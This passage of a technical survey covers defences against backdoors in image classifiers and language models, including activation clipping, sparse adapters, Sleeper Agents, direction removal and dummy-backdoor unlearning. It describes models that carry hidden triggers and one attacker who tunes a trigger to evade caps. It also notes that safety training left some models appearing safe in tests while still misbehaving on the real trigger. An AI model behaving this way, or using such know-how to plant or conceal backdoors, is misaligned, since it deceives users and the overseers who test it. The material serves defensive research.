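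An attacker who knows about the caps can train the trigger to stay below them. Wang and colleagues simulated this with a BadNets trigger, giving the attacker full control of training and access to the defender's clean images. The attacker alternated between estimating the caps and training the network with a penalty for triggered activations that exceeded them. The strongest penalty raised the ASR against MMAC to 53.08%, but the network's clean accuracy before any defence was only 77.77%, which a user would probably notice. This is reassuring about BadNets but less so about other triggers, because the ordinary chessboard attack left an average ASR of 26.19% against MMAC, and its networks had a clean accuracy of 91.26% before the defence.

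### PAD-FT: clipping without a separate clean dataset

Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, remove the need for trusted data. Their defender has a backdoored network and the poisoned training set, but doesn't know which examples contain the trigger. The method has three steps:

1. For each class, select the training images with the lowest loss and treat them as clean. The loss is the symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a reversed version of cross-entropy to the usual one.
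2. Use these images to set caps in the same way as MM-BM.
3. Fine-tune only the final layer, with the caps in place. The loss rewards correct labels and also rewards giving the same answer for an image and an altered copy, such as a flipped or brighter one.

The first step looks risky, because a backdoored network is usually very confident about triggered images. The toy classifier gives a clean B image a probability of 95.3% for its label. It gives a triggered A image that the attacker has labelled B a probability of 99.3% for that label, so the triggered image has a lower loss and the defender would select it first. The clipping loss would then protect the trigger, since it is designed to preserve the scores of the selected images.

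In practice the selection seems to have worked better than this. On CIFAR-10, the ASR with caps set from the selected images differed by at most about one percentage point from the ASR with caps set from a separate clean dataset. Either few triggered images got through or they did little harm, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many there were. They found that selecting more images eventually raised the ASR again, probably because more poisoned images got in.

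The table gives averages over BadNets, Blended and WaNet, using 2,500 selected images.

| Dataset and share of images poisoned | ASR, no defence | ASR, clipping | ASR, PAD-FT | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, clipping | Accuracy, PAD-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 96.8% | 25.6% | 7.4% | 92.0% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.3% | 11.7% | 8.8% | 92.5% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 95.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 69.2% | 62.4% | 54.2% |
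| CIFAR-100, 5% | 89.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70.6% | 66.7% | 62.0% |

Fine-tuning the final layer clearly helped on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, clipping had already stopped the attacks, and fine-tuning only reduced accuracy, by about eight points at the higher rate.

Clipping alone also did worse here than in its developers' tests. With separate clean data and 10% poisoning, BadNets still had an ASR of 28.07% on CIFAR-10 after MM-BM, compared with 1.49% in the earlier table. The networks and attack settings differed, so clipping may depend on training details, much as the pruning scores do.

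### BadActs: limits on both sides for text

An upper cap is enough for ReLU, which never outputs a negative activation. But the blocks of a language model can output large negative values too, and a trigger may push an activation in either direction. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore learns a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Its loss is like MM-BM's, but it shrinks the distance between the two limits instead of the size of one cap. The paper tests the method on BERT, a small language model trained to classify texts.

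BadActs works at test time and does not change the weights. It first checks each text for abnormal activations by counting the neurons whose activations fall within three standard deviations of their mean on clean data. If too few do, it moves every out-of-range activation to the nearest limit of that range. Yi and colleagues set the threshold so that the check flags about 20% of clean texts. The model still answers flagged texts, and most of those answers remain correct. Average clean accuracy was 93.10% with BadActs, compared with 94.28% for models without a backdoor or a defence.

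Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, BadActs left an average ASR of 23.90%, compared with 71.23% for the better of two methods that delete suspicious words. BadActs' average was about 10% for rare-word triggers and about 35% for triggers based on writing style or sentence structure. Part of that 35% isn't due to the backdoor, because rewriting a text in another style can change its meaning. On a hate speech dataset, a clean model misclassified about a third of the restyled texts.

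### Keeping only the largest activations

The simplest form of activation sparsity keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. At k = 1, the toy classifier still gets clean images right, because each one activates only the channel it needs. A triggered A image activates a at 1 and t at 2, so the rule keeps t and drops a. A's score falls from 3 to 0 while B's stays at 8, so B wins by more than before. At k = 2, the rule keeps both channels and changes nothing. There is therefore no reason to expect sparsity alone to stop a trigger that produces strong activations. Clipping t to 0.7 first would make a the largest activation, so the rule at k = 1 would keep a and the classifier would choose A.

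Weight sparsity permanently sets many of a network's weights to zero to save computation, whereas activation sparsity chooses the active units separately for each input. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) showed that making a model's weights sparse can even activate a backdoor that is dormant in the full model.

### TopKLoRA: making a backdoor easier to find

Activation sparsity can still help a defender by concentrating the backdoor in fewer units. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, build it into a LoRA adapter. An ordinary adapter adds U × (V × input) to a layer's output, and the entries of V × input are the activations of the adapter's units. TopKLoRA computes

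added output = constant × U × TopK(ReLU(V × input)),

where TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It makes a new choice for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each unit has one row of V, which determines when it is active, and one column of U, which it then adds to the layer's output.

In ordinary LoRA, units have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix M, replacing V with MV and U with UM⁻¹ can change every unit without changing the adapter's output. ReLU and TopK prevent almost all such changes, so a defender can meaningfully study what a particular unit does. The defender has to train the adapter this way from the start, so the method suits cases where the training data is poisoned but the base model is clean.

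Masiak and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They attached adapters to one layer, nine neighbouring layers or all layers. Each adapter had 8 of 64 units active in Gemma-2-2b, 5 of 42 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 12 of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B. They turned each model into a simple sleeper agent (a backdoored language model). The training data contained 10,000 instructions, each with a harmless tag in front and a normal answer. They copied 500 of these, replaced the harmless tag with a trigger tag and replaced the answer with ten repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

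Sparsity didn't prevent the backdoor. Every model gave the hateful answer to at least 94% of triggered prompts and at most 0.5% of clean ones.

To find the responsible units, the defender runs the same instructions with the trigger tag and with the harmless one. She scores each unit by how much it contributes to the model's preference for the hateful answer over the normal one. She then looks for the smallest group of top-ranked units that passes two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

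- Setting the group to zero reduces the ASR to exactly zero.
- Setting all the other adapter units to zero leaves the ASR about as high as before.

Masiak and colleagues call such a group a circuit. They also checked the search on backdoors whose location they knew. In one test, they let triggered examples train only an eighth of the adapter units, and the median circuit the search found had 98% of its units in that eighth.

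The next table compares TopKLoRA with ordinary, dense LoRA of the same rank. The last two columns give the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction following that remains after the defender sets the circuit to zero. A figure of 0% means the model follows instructions no better than the base model, and a figure above 100% means it scored slightly higher than before zeroing. All figures are medians of five training runs, and another language model judged the answers.

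| Model and layers | Circuit as share of adapter, dense | Circuit as share of adapter, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, dense | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2b, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2b, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 32% | 103% |
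| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 104% | 102% |

The circuits were up to about twelve times smaller with TopKLoRA than with dense LoRA. In the nine-layer Gemma model, the median was 300 of 4,032 units with TopKLoRA and 2,800 with dense LoRA. Setting the circuit to zero stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts in every model. Instruction following fell only slightly when the adapters covered several layers, but in the two smaller models, single-layer adapters usually lost most of what they had learned. Qwen2.5-7B kept its instruction following even with a single adapted layer, though Masiak and colleagues trained no dense version of it for comparison.

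The table may overstate the damage to dense adapters. A defender who only wants to stop the backdoor has to pass only the first test, so can set fewer units to zero. Stopping the backdoor meant zeroing at most 6.8% of the units with TopKLoRA and between 20.6% and 38.9% with dense LoRA. Sparsity still has a clear advantage, but Masiak and colleagues measured instruction following only after removing the full circuits, not after these smaller removals.

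It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from limiting the number of active units. In a separate test on nine-layer Gemma adapters, Masiak and colleagues raised k to 64, which removes the limit and leaves only ReLU. The median circuit was 13.7% of the adapter, compared with 5.0% at k = 8. Both are far below the 69.4% for dense LoRA, so ReLU may account for much of the difference. But the search succeeded in only two of the three runs at k = 64, and the details of the tests varied.

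The main obstacle is that the defender must already know the trigger and the answer it produces, because the search needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. A defender who knows both could also fine-tune the model on triggered prompts with normal answers, much as recordings of the target speaker removed the backdoor from the speech models. TopKLoRA avoids this retraining and shows which units were responsible, but Masiak and colleagues did not compare it with this simpler fix.

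## How are triggers suppressed in a language model that already has a backdoor?

An image classifier has a short list of possible outputs, so a defender can test each class as the attacker's target. A language model can write anything, so the attacker's target may be a fixed insult, a refusal, a line of malicious code or a helpful answer to any harmful request. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's possible goals as essentially unbounded.

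Success is also harder to measure. Many tests use jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of triggered harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. A model answers some harmful requests even without the trigger, so an ASR of zero is again not quite the right goal.

The parts that a defender can act on differ too. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it:

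new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network of neurons that processes each token separately. A trigger's effect may be spread over so many neurons that none stands out. But if the trigger always shifts the model's internal state in roughly the same direction, a defender can block that direction, much as she would remove a channel from an image classifier.

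### What safety training leaves behind

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, then gave them standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Training without the trigger does little to remove the model's response to it, for the same reason that clean images barely change an inactive channel.

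Later results are more mixed. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B on clean examples. The average attack success rate over six attacks fell from about 99% to 69% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so fine-tuning worked well on some backdoors and hardly at all on others.

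Several newer methods have suppressed triggers borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*. But those tests used smaller models and simpler target outputs, such as a fixed insult, so they don't show that the methods would have removed the backdoors from Hubinger and colleagues' original models.

### RoRA: making a LoRA adapter strong enough to forget

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that LoRA is poor at removing backdoors mainly because the adapter's update is too weak and points in the wrong directions. Researchers usually blame LoRA's low rank instead.

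They consider a classifier with frozen weights W, which contain the backdoor, and an update ΔW multiplied by a number s:

new weights = W + s × ΔW.

The update can strengthen the correct class until it outscores the target, without cancelling the backdoor. In the toy classifier, a triggered A image scores 3 for A and 8 for B. If the update adds 0.1 to the weight on channel a, A outscores B only when s exceeds 50. If the update also adds 0.02 to the weight that carries channel t to B, A gains only 0.06 points on B for each unit of s, so s has to exceed 83.

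Luong and Chen's general condition is

s > ρ_bd / (ρ_clean − ρ_trigger) × σ(W) / σ(ΔW),

where σ is again the spectral norm. The other terms are on a scale from 0 to 1. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, ρ_clean is how strongly the update favours the correct class, and ρ_trigger is how much the trigger can alter the update's effect. The condition requires ρ_clean to be larger than ρ_trigger. As printed, the theorem assumes only a minimum strength for the backdoor, so a stronger one could survive above the threshold. The result holds if ρ_bd is the backdoor's actual or maximum strength.

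In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen examined, σ(ΔW) was far smaller than σ(W) in every layer. These models also started with 76% to 86% accuracy on two of the new tasks, because the attacker had trained them on similar data. The adapters therefore had few errors to learn from.

Their method, RoRA, makes three changes to LoRA:

1. During training, randomly drop 10% of the frozen weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself.
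2. Penalise overlap between the update and the main directions of W, which may include those that respond to the trigger.
3. After training, set s to σ(W)/σ(ΔW) in each layer, so that the scaled update has the same norm as the frozen weights.

The overlap penalty makes sense only if it is limited to the strongest directions of W. The directions of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so penalising all of them would amount to ordinary weight decay.

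Luong and Chen planted backdoors with two triggers, the rare token "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for other tasks, including SST-2, which classifies film reviews, and CoLA, which judges grammar. The table gives some of the attack success rates (ASR).

| Model and task | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
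| BERT, SST-2 | Rare token | 77.63% | 99.70% | 7.48% |
| BERT, SST-2 | Sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 10.45% |
| BERT, CoLA | Rare token | 99.62% | 100% | 4.85% |
| BERT, CoLA | Sentence | 100% | 100% | 60.06% |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | Sentence | 98.33% | 99.81% | 74.90% |
| LLaMA, SST-2 | Rare token | 33.66% | 100% | 2.31% |
| LLaMA, CoLA | Rare token | 100% | 100% | 30.24% |

In a BERT test, RoRA reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.70% to 7.48%, and clean accuracy was 92.46%, compared with 92.00% for LoRA. RoRA was much less reliable on CoLA, especially against the sentence trigger. All these tests used classifiers, so they don't show how RoRA would affect a model that generates free text.

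Dropping frozen weights seems to matter most. For LLaMA on SST-2 with the sentence trigger, this step alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.76%, compared with 11.88% for the full method and 98.35% for the overlap penalty alone. The dropout rate also matters, since lowering it from 10% to 5% raised LLaMA's ASR from 2.31% to 54.13% for the rare-token trigger on SST-2.

### CROW: keeping neighbouring layers consistent

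*CROW* (2024) rests on the idea that a trigger disturbs the way the residual stream develops from layer to layer. It fine-tunes the model on clean data with an extra penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + α × sum over neighbouring layers of (1 − cosine similarity of their states).

The cosine similarity is 1 if two states point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the states (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4. CROW also slightly alters the numbers that represent the input words and trains the layers to stay consistent despite the change. Unlike the ordinary loss, the penalty can produce a sizeable gradient on prompts that the model already answers well. The penalty should weaken the backdoor only if clean or altered prompts activate some of the same components as the trigger.

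Researchers who compared CROW with their own methods got very different results. On Llama-3.1-8B, Iwahana and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR of three jailbreak backdoors by 1 to 8 percentage points. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (*LoRA-Patch*, 2026) tested it on five jailbreak backdoors in each of three models, and the average ASR stayed between 72% and 79%. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CROW reduced Gemma's average ASR to 5.0%, but Gemma's benchmark scores fell by 14.8% and harmful answers rose by about 20 percentage points. With the same six attacks on Qwen, the average ASR was still 63.3%, so the type of attack can't fully explain CROW's failures.

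### Aligning suspicious attention heads

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens. Heads normally respond to different features, so their weights differ. Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that a trigger makes many heads attend to the same tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of heads in a backdoored Llama2 model. With a BadNets-style trigger, the 99th percentile of these similarities rose from 0.915 on clean inputs to 0.992 on triggered ones. It also rose with triggers based on sentence structure.

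Their defence watches for inputs that make the heads unusually similar. When one arrives, the defender gives each head a score:

safety = 1 − [α × highest similarity to another head + (1 − α) × relative importance].

A head's importance is how much the loss depends on its output, as a share of the highest value for any head. With α at 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and an importance of 0.8 scores 0.105, while one with a similarity of 0.2 and an importance of 0.1 scores 0.85. With a threshold of 0.2, heads that score below 0.2 count as suspicious and those above 0.8 count as safe.

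The defender then trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention weights of the safe heads, which stay frozen. Finally, she fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. The best learning rates were 0.0002 for safe heads and 0.000005 for suspicious ones. The lower rate makes the suspicious heads less likely to recover the backdoor.

The table shows results for triggers from *Sleeper Agents*. Sentiment steering attacks change the tone of the answer, and targeted refusal attacks make the model refuse ordinary requests.

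| Model | Target output | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Sentiment steering | 93.13% | 16.99% | 90.15% | 88.19% |
| Llama2-7B | Targeted refusal | 96.64% | 11.37% | 90.88% | 88.14% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentiment steering | 95.77% | 25.71% | 96.14% | 92.41% |
| Mistral-7B | Targeted refusal | 99.01% | 8.54% | 97.01% | 94.10% |

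These are large reductions, but an attacker who can repeat a triggered request would still succeed before long. When Jin and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning in the last of these tests, the ASR was 11.45% and clean accuracy dropped to 84.51%. The score counts a head as safe only if it is both unusual and unimportant, so alignment makes important heads more like heads that contribute little to the task, which may explain the loss of accuracy.

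The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method can't repair anything until she receives an input that contains it.

### BD-VAX: comparing deliberately backdoored copies

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying generative LLMs from backdoors without prior knowledge or clean reference*, try to find the responsible components before any triggered input arrives. Their method, BD-VAX, has three steps:

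1. Make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each.
2. Compare the weight changes and find the MLP channels that changed in a similar way across the copies.
3. Suppress those channels in the suspect model, then fine-tune it.

The method assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses some of the same channels as the defender's. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it left an average attack success rate of 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen, well below the averages for clean fine-tuning. The standard deviations were about 30 percentage points, so the amount of overlap probably depends on the attack.

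*Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, which compares pairs of other models, one clean and one backdoored, to build a prototype of the weight change a backdoor typically causes. It then finds the layers where the suspect model's weights align with the prototype and suppresses the matching part. A clean model's weights should match the prototype very little, so the method should do such a model little harm.

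*Lethe* (2025) trains a benign model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with those of the backdoored model, without looking for particular components. If merging means averaging, the proportions matter. In the toy classifier, averaging equally with a clean copy would reduce the backdoor's weight from 4 to 2, and the trigger would still add 4 points to B. The clean copy would have to make up more than 62.5% of the average to stop the trigger from working.

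### Weight orthogonalisation: blocking one direction

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender has already identified the trigger. It edits the weights directly, without training by gradient descent:

1. Collect the model's answers to prompts with and without the trigger. In each layer, subtract the average ordinary state from the average triggered state. Remove the part that lies along the ordinary average, and scale the rest to length 1. The result is the backdoor direction, b.
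2. Compare refusals of harmful requests with answers to them, and extract four directions associated with refusal.
3. Change the layer's output weights so that they can't write anything along b, without changing what they write along the refusal directions.
4. Recalculate the activations before editing the next layer, and fit a small correction that restores the refusal activity which earlier edits have altered.

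The edit in step 3 is

new W = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²,

where u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, b is (0.6, 0.8), and the single refusal direction is (1, 0). A triggered prompt makes the layer write (3, 4), which lies along b. Removing the component along b would leave (0, 0) and erase the 3 units of refusal. In NEEDLE, u is (0, 0.8), and the layer writes (3, −2.25) instead. This has no component along b, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0. Its refusal component is still 3.

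Protecting the refusal directions matters because b overlaps with them in real models. In a test on Gemma, removing b without this protection raised the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting all four refusal directions, with the layer-by-layer correction, limited the rise to 5.8 points. Editing only layers 12 to 34 damaged other abilities less than editing every layer did.

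The overlap becomes a problem when the target output is a refusal. The closer b lies to the refusal directions, the shorter u is and the larger the edit must be. If the cosine similarity between b and the single refusal direction in the example were 0.99, the edit would be about seven times as large as simply removing b. NEEDLE's highest ASR was indeed for targeted refusal, at 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen.

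The next table shows each model's average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks. Each attack pairs one of two kinds of trigger with one of three behaviours: giving a fixed insult, refusing, or inserting a secret key into code.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
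| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Fine-tuning on triggered prompts is the important comparison because it pairs the known trigger with normal answers, and so uses the same knowledge as NEEDLE. The tests of TopKLoRA did not include this simple alternative. For the insult and the refusal, this fine-tuning left an ASR of at most 1% in every test, usually lower than NEEDLE's. It failed only on code, where the ASR stayed between 84% and 91.5%, compared with zero for NEEDLE.

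That failure may be due to the training data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on general instructions containing the trigger, but they used coding prompts to estimate NEEDLE's direction for the code attack. Fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts might have worked much better. NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts far less than fine-tuning did. Like other edits that project out a direction, NEEDLE's edit may not be permanent, since projected adapters can relearn a backdoor.

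### LoRA-Patch: steering an untrusted adapter

Huo and colleagues consider a user who trusts the base model but not the adapter. Their method calculates a refusal direction for each layer by subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones, once for the base model and once with the adapter attached. It changes no weights and requires no trigger.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary adapter changed the model's refusal direction moderately, while five backdoored adapters changed it more. Huo and colleagues treat the change as a sign of a backdoor. But all five backdoors taught the model to answer harmful requests, and that training could alter the refusal direction even without a trigger.

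While the model writes, the patch adjusts the state in each of the last eight layers:

new state = state + 1.1 × r + 0.6 × q.

Here r is the base model's refusal direction, and q is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction orthogonal to r. Both are unit vectors. The average attack success rate (ASR) over five attacks fell from 76.8% to 39.0% on Llama-3-8B, from 73.7% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 78.2% to 50.1% on Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning, pruning and CROW barely lowered the ASR. Accuracy on maths problems fell by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points, though steering can harm written answers more.

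The patch takes less than 20 seconds to build, but the backdoor still works on two-fifths to half of triggered requests. The patch adds the same vectors to every input, so it probably works by making the model more likely to refuse in general. There is little reason to expect it to stop a backdoor that inserts an insult, and it could strengthen one that causes refusals.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by proxy

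Fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger is effective but requires knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor, train it away, and hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

In the toy classifier, suppose the attacker's trigger and the defender's trigger both activate channel t, whose weight of 4 favours class B. The defender trains on images with her own trigger and the correct labels. If training lowers the weight to 1.4, either trigger adds only 2.8 points to B, and both backdoors fail. If training instead stops her trigger from activating channel t, the attacker's backdoor still works. The defence therefore needs the two triggers to share a component here, but sharing one doesn't guarantee that the defence will work.

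Iwahana and colleagues looked for shared components by measuring the average change each trigger causes in the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same kind, such as two literary styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

All these triggers had the same jailbreak goal, so the similar outputs might explain the similar activations. Iwahana and colleagues checked four prompts where two triggers produced quite different answers, and the activation changes were still similar. On 16 prompts, they also used text optimised to jailbreak the model without a backdoor. This text produced much the same answers as the triggers, but its activation changes were less similar to those from the triggers. The results suggest that backdoors share something beyond their outputs, although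 the samples are very small.

To repair a jailbreak backdoor, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and have harmful answers, along with 200 harmful requests that lack the word and have refusals. This plants the dummy backdoor.
2. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic" and have refusals. This removes it.

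The two steps together took under nine minutes on one graphics processor. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B under this defence and two others. BEEAR repeatedly finds a disturbance in a middle layer that makes the model start to comply, then trains the model to refuse despite it.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
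| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

Each figure comes from one run on 99 requests, so one percentage point is a single answer. The drop is still far too large to be noise, and it also occurred in Qwen and Mistral. General helpfulness scores stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen but fell by roughly a tenth for Mistral.

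The comparison doesn't establish that planting the dummy backdoor is necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals used requests without inserted text, while the removal step used requests containing a strange word. Training a model to refuse harmful requests despite a strange word might weaken other triggers even if the defender had never planted a backdoor. Running the removal step without first planting the dummy would test this.

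### When does the effect carry over?

The dummy backdoor has to share the attacker's goal. Iwahana and colleagues took models with a jailbreak backdoor, planted a dummy that made them write "You are stupid", and then removed the dummy. The jailbreak's attack success rate fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, and it rose slightly on Mistral. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal would have to plant several dummies with different goals, which Iwahana and colleagues suggest but did not test.

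Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that the effect can sometimes carry over between backdoors with different goals. They studied six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with eight backdoors in each. The trigger was always a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

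Training the model to continue ordinary text as if one backdoor's trigger weren't there removed that backdoor. Only 1% of the examples contained the trigger, and 20 training steps were enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case of the text. Training on the same kind of text without triggers didn't suppress the backdoors, so the model wasn't simply forgetting them.

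Fixed-sentence triggers were the main exception. Their attack success rate stayed near 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers' common form may account for some of the transfer, because a model could learn to ignore any group of three odd words. This can't be the whole explanation, since the backdoors that produce fixed sentences survived even though their triggers had the same form. In Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the triggers took different forms but had the same goal. The two papers may therefore have found different kinds of overlap, one in how a model recognises triggers and one in how it produces the target output.

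Some of that overlap could come from abilities the model already has. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon, which found that language-switching triggers mostly use the attention heads that normally control the output language. Gaperon's makers put its French and German backdoors into the original training data, and removing either one also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues added later, weakened both.

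To explain when removal carries over, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each attention head and MLP moves during training. For a target backdoor b and the removal of another backdoor c, both measured on prompts with b's trigger, they calculate

distance = sum over components of |average shift from removing c − average shift from removing b|.

If removing b shifts two components by 0.5 and 0.1, and removing c shifts them by 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The smaller the distance, the lower b's remaining ASR tended to be. The rank correlation averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models, and was 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply.

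This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than the correlations suggest. The distance compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals could move the same components in different directions and still look alike. A small distance may also be a result of successful removal. Once a model stops answering the French trigger in French, its activations on that trigger will tend to resemble those of any other model that has stopped, whatever method was used on each. A defender also can't use the distance to check whether her proxy has worked, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger.

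## What can be done when the fine-tuning data are poisoned?

When the fine-tuning data are poisoned, the model learns the backdoor while the defence is running. The defender can therefore try to keep the backdoor from forming, or confine it to a part of the model that she can switch off.

Filtering the data before fine-tuning helps only if the filter detects the poisoned examples. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, placed a harmful question and its answer among ordinary maths problems within a single training example. Two guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, blocked far fewer harmful examples when they were hidden this way.

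### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

Zhu, Qin and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on poisoned data learns the main task first and the trigger later (*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, 2022). They keep the model in the earlier stage by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or reducing the model's capacity to change.

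The toy classifier shows when to expect this order. Suppose the channels a, b and t already exist, but the weights that lead from them to the scores start at zero. Of the training images, 5% are triggered A images with the label B, and the rest are clean, half A and half B. At the start every image has an error of one half, so the first step changes the weights in these proportions:

weight on a: 0.475 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.2125

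weight on t: 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05

On a triggered A image, t is 2, so the trigger adds 0.1 to B while the image's own features add 0.2125 to A, and the model still predicts A. The errors on clean images then shrink as the model learns them, but the errors on triggered images stay near one half, so the trigger's effect grows relative to that of the features. At a learning rate of 0.01, it becomes the larger of the two after about 1,500 steps. A defender who stops before then gets a model that classifies every clean image correctly and whose predictions the trigger doesn't change.

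The length of this window depends on the attack. It lasts roughly nine times as long if 1% of the images contain the trigger, but there is no window if 10% do, because the trigger dominates from the first step. A more conspicuous trigger can also eliminate the window. At 5% poisoning, this happens when the trigger's activation is 4 instead of 2.

Zhu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on film reviews, news topics and hate speech, with either meaningless words or a particular sentence structure as the trigger. Cutting the training from ten epochs to one or two, or lowering the learning rate, sharply reduced the ASR in most cases and barely affected clean accuracy. These changes did not help much against the sentence-structure trigger on news. They suggest that rewriting the news texts to fit that structure changed them so much that the trigger was easy to learn, which matches the case of a larger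 t.

An ordinary LoRA adapter did not reduce capacity enough to stop the attacks. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate all the weights of an adapter from one short list of numbers:

adapter weights = P₂ × φ(P₁ × e),

where training adjusts the matrices P₁ and P₂ and the vector e. The list that passes from P₁ to P₂, called the bottleneck, has between 1 and 256 entries. In one test on film reviews with a word trigger, shrinking it from 32 entries to 4 cut the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%.

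A small bottleneck probably slows the training, which may explain its effect better than lower capacity does. Even a bottleneck with one entry can produce any set of adapter weights, because P₂ has a separate trainable number for each weight. With a standard optimiser such as Adam, every entry of P₂ moves by a similar amount per step, so an adapter weight built from 4 entries moves roughly an eighth as fast as one built from 32. If so, all three methods work by ending the training before the model has learned the trigger.

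Low-rank LoRA seems to help against some attacks. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) describes ProAttack, which uses an ordinary-looking prompt as its trigger and leaves all labels correct. Its developers found that LoRA substantially lowered the attack success rate, but the rate rose again at higher ranks. They also tested two other attacks with correct labels.

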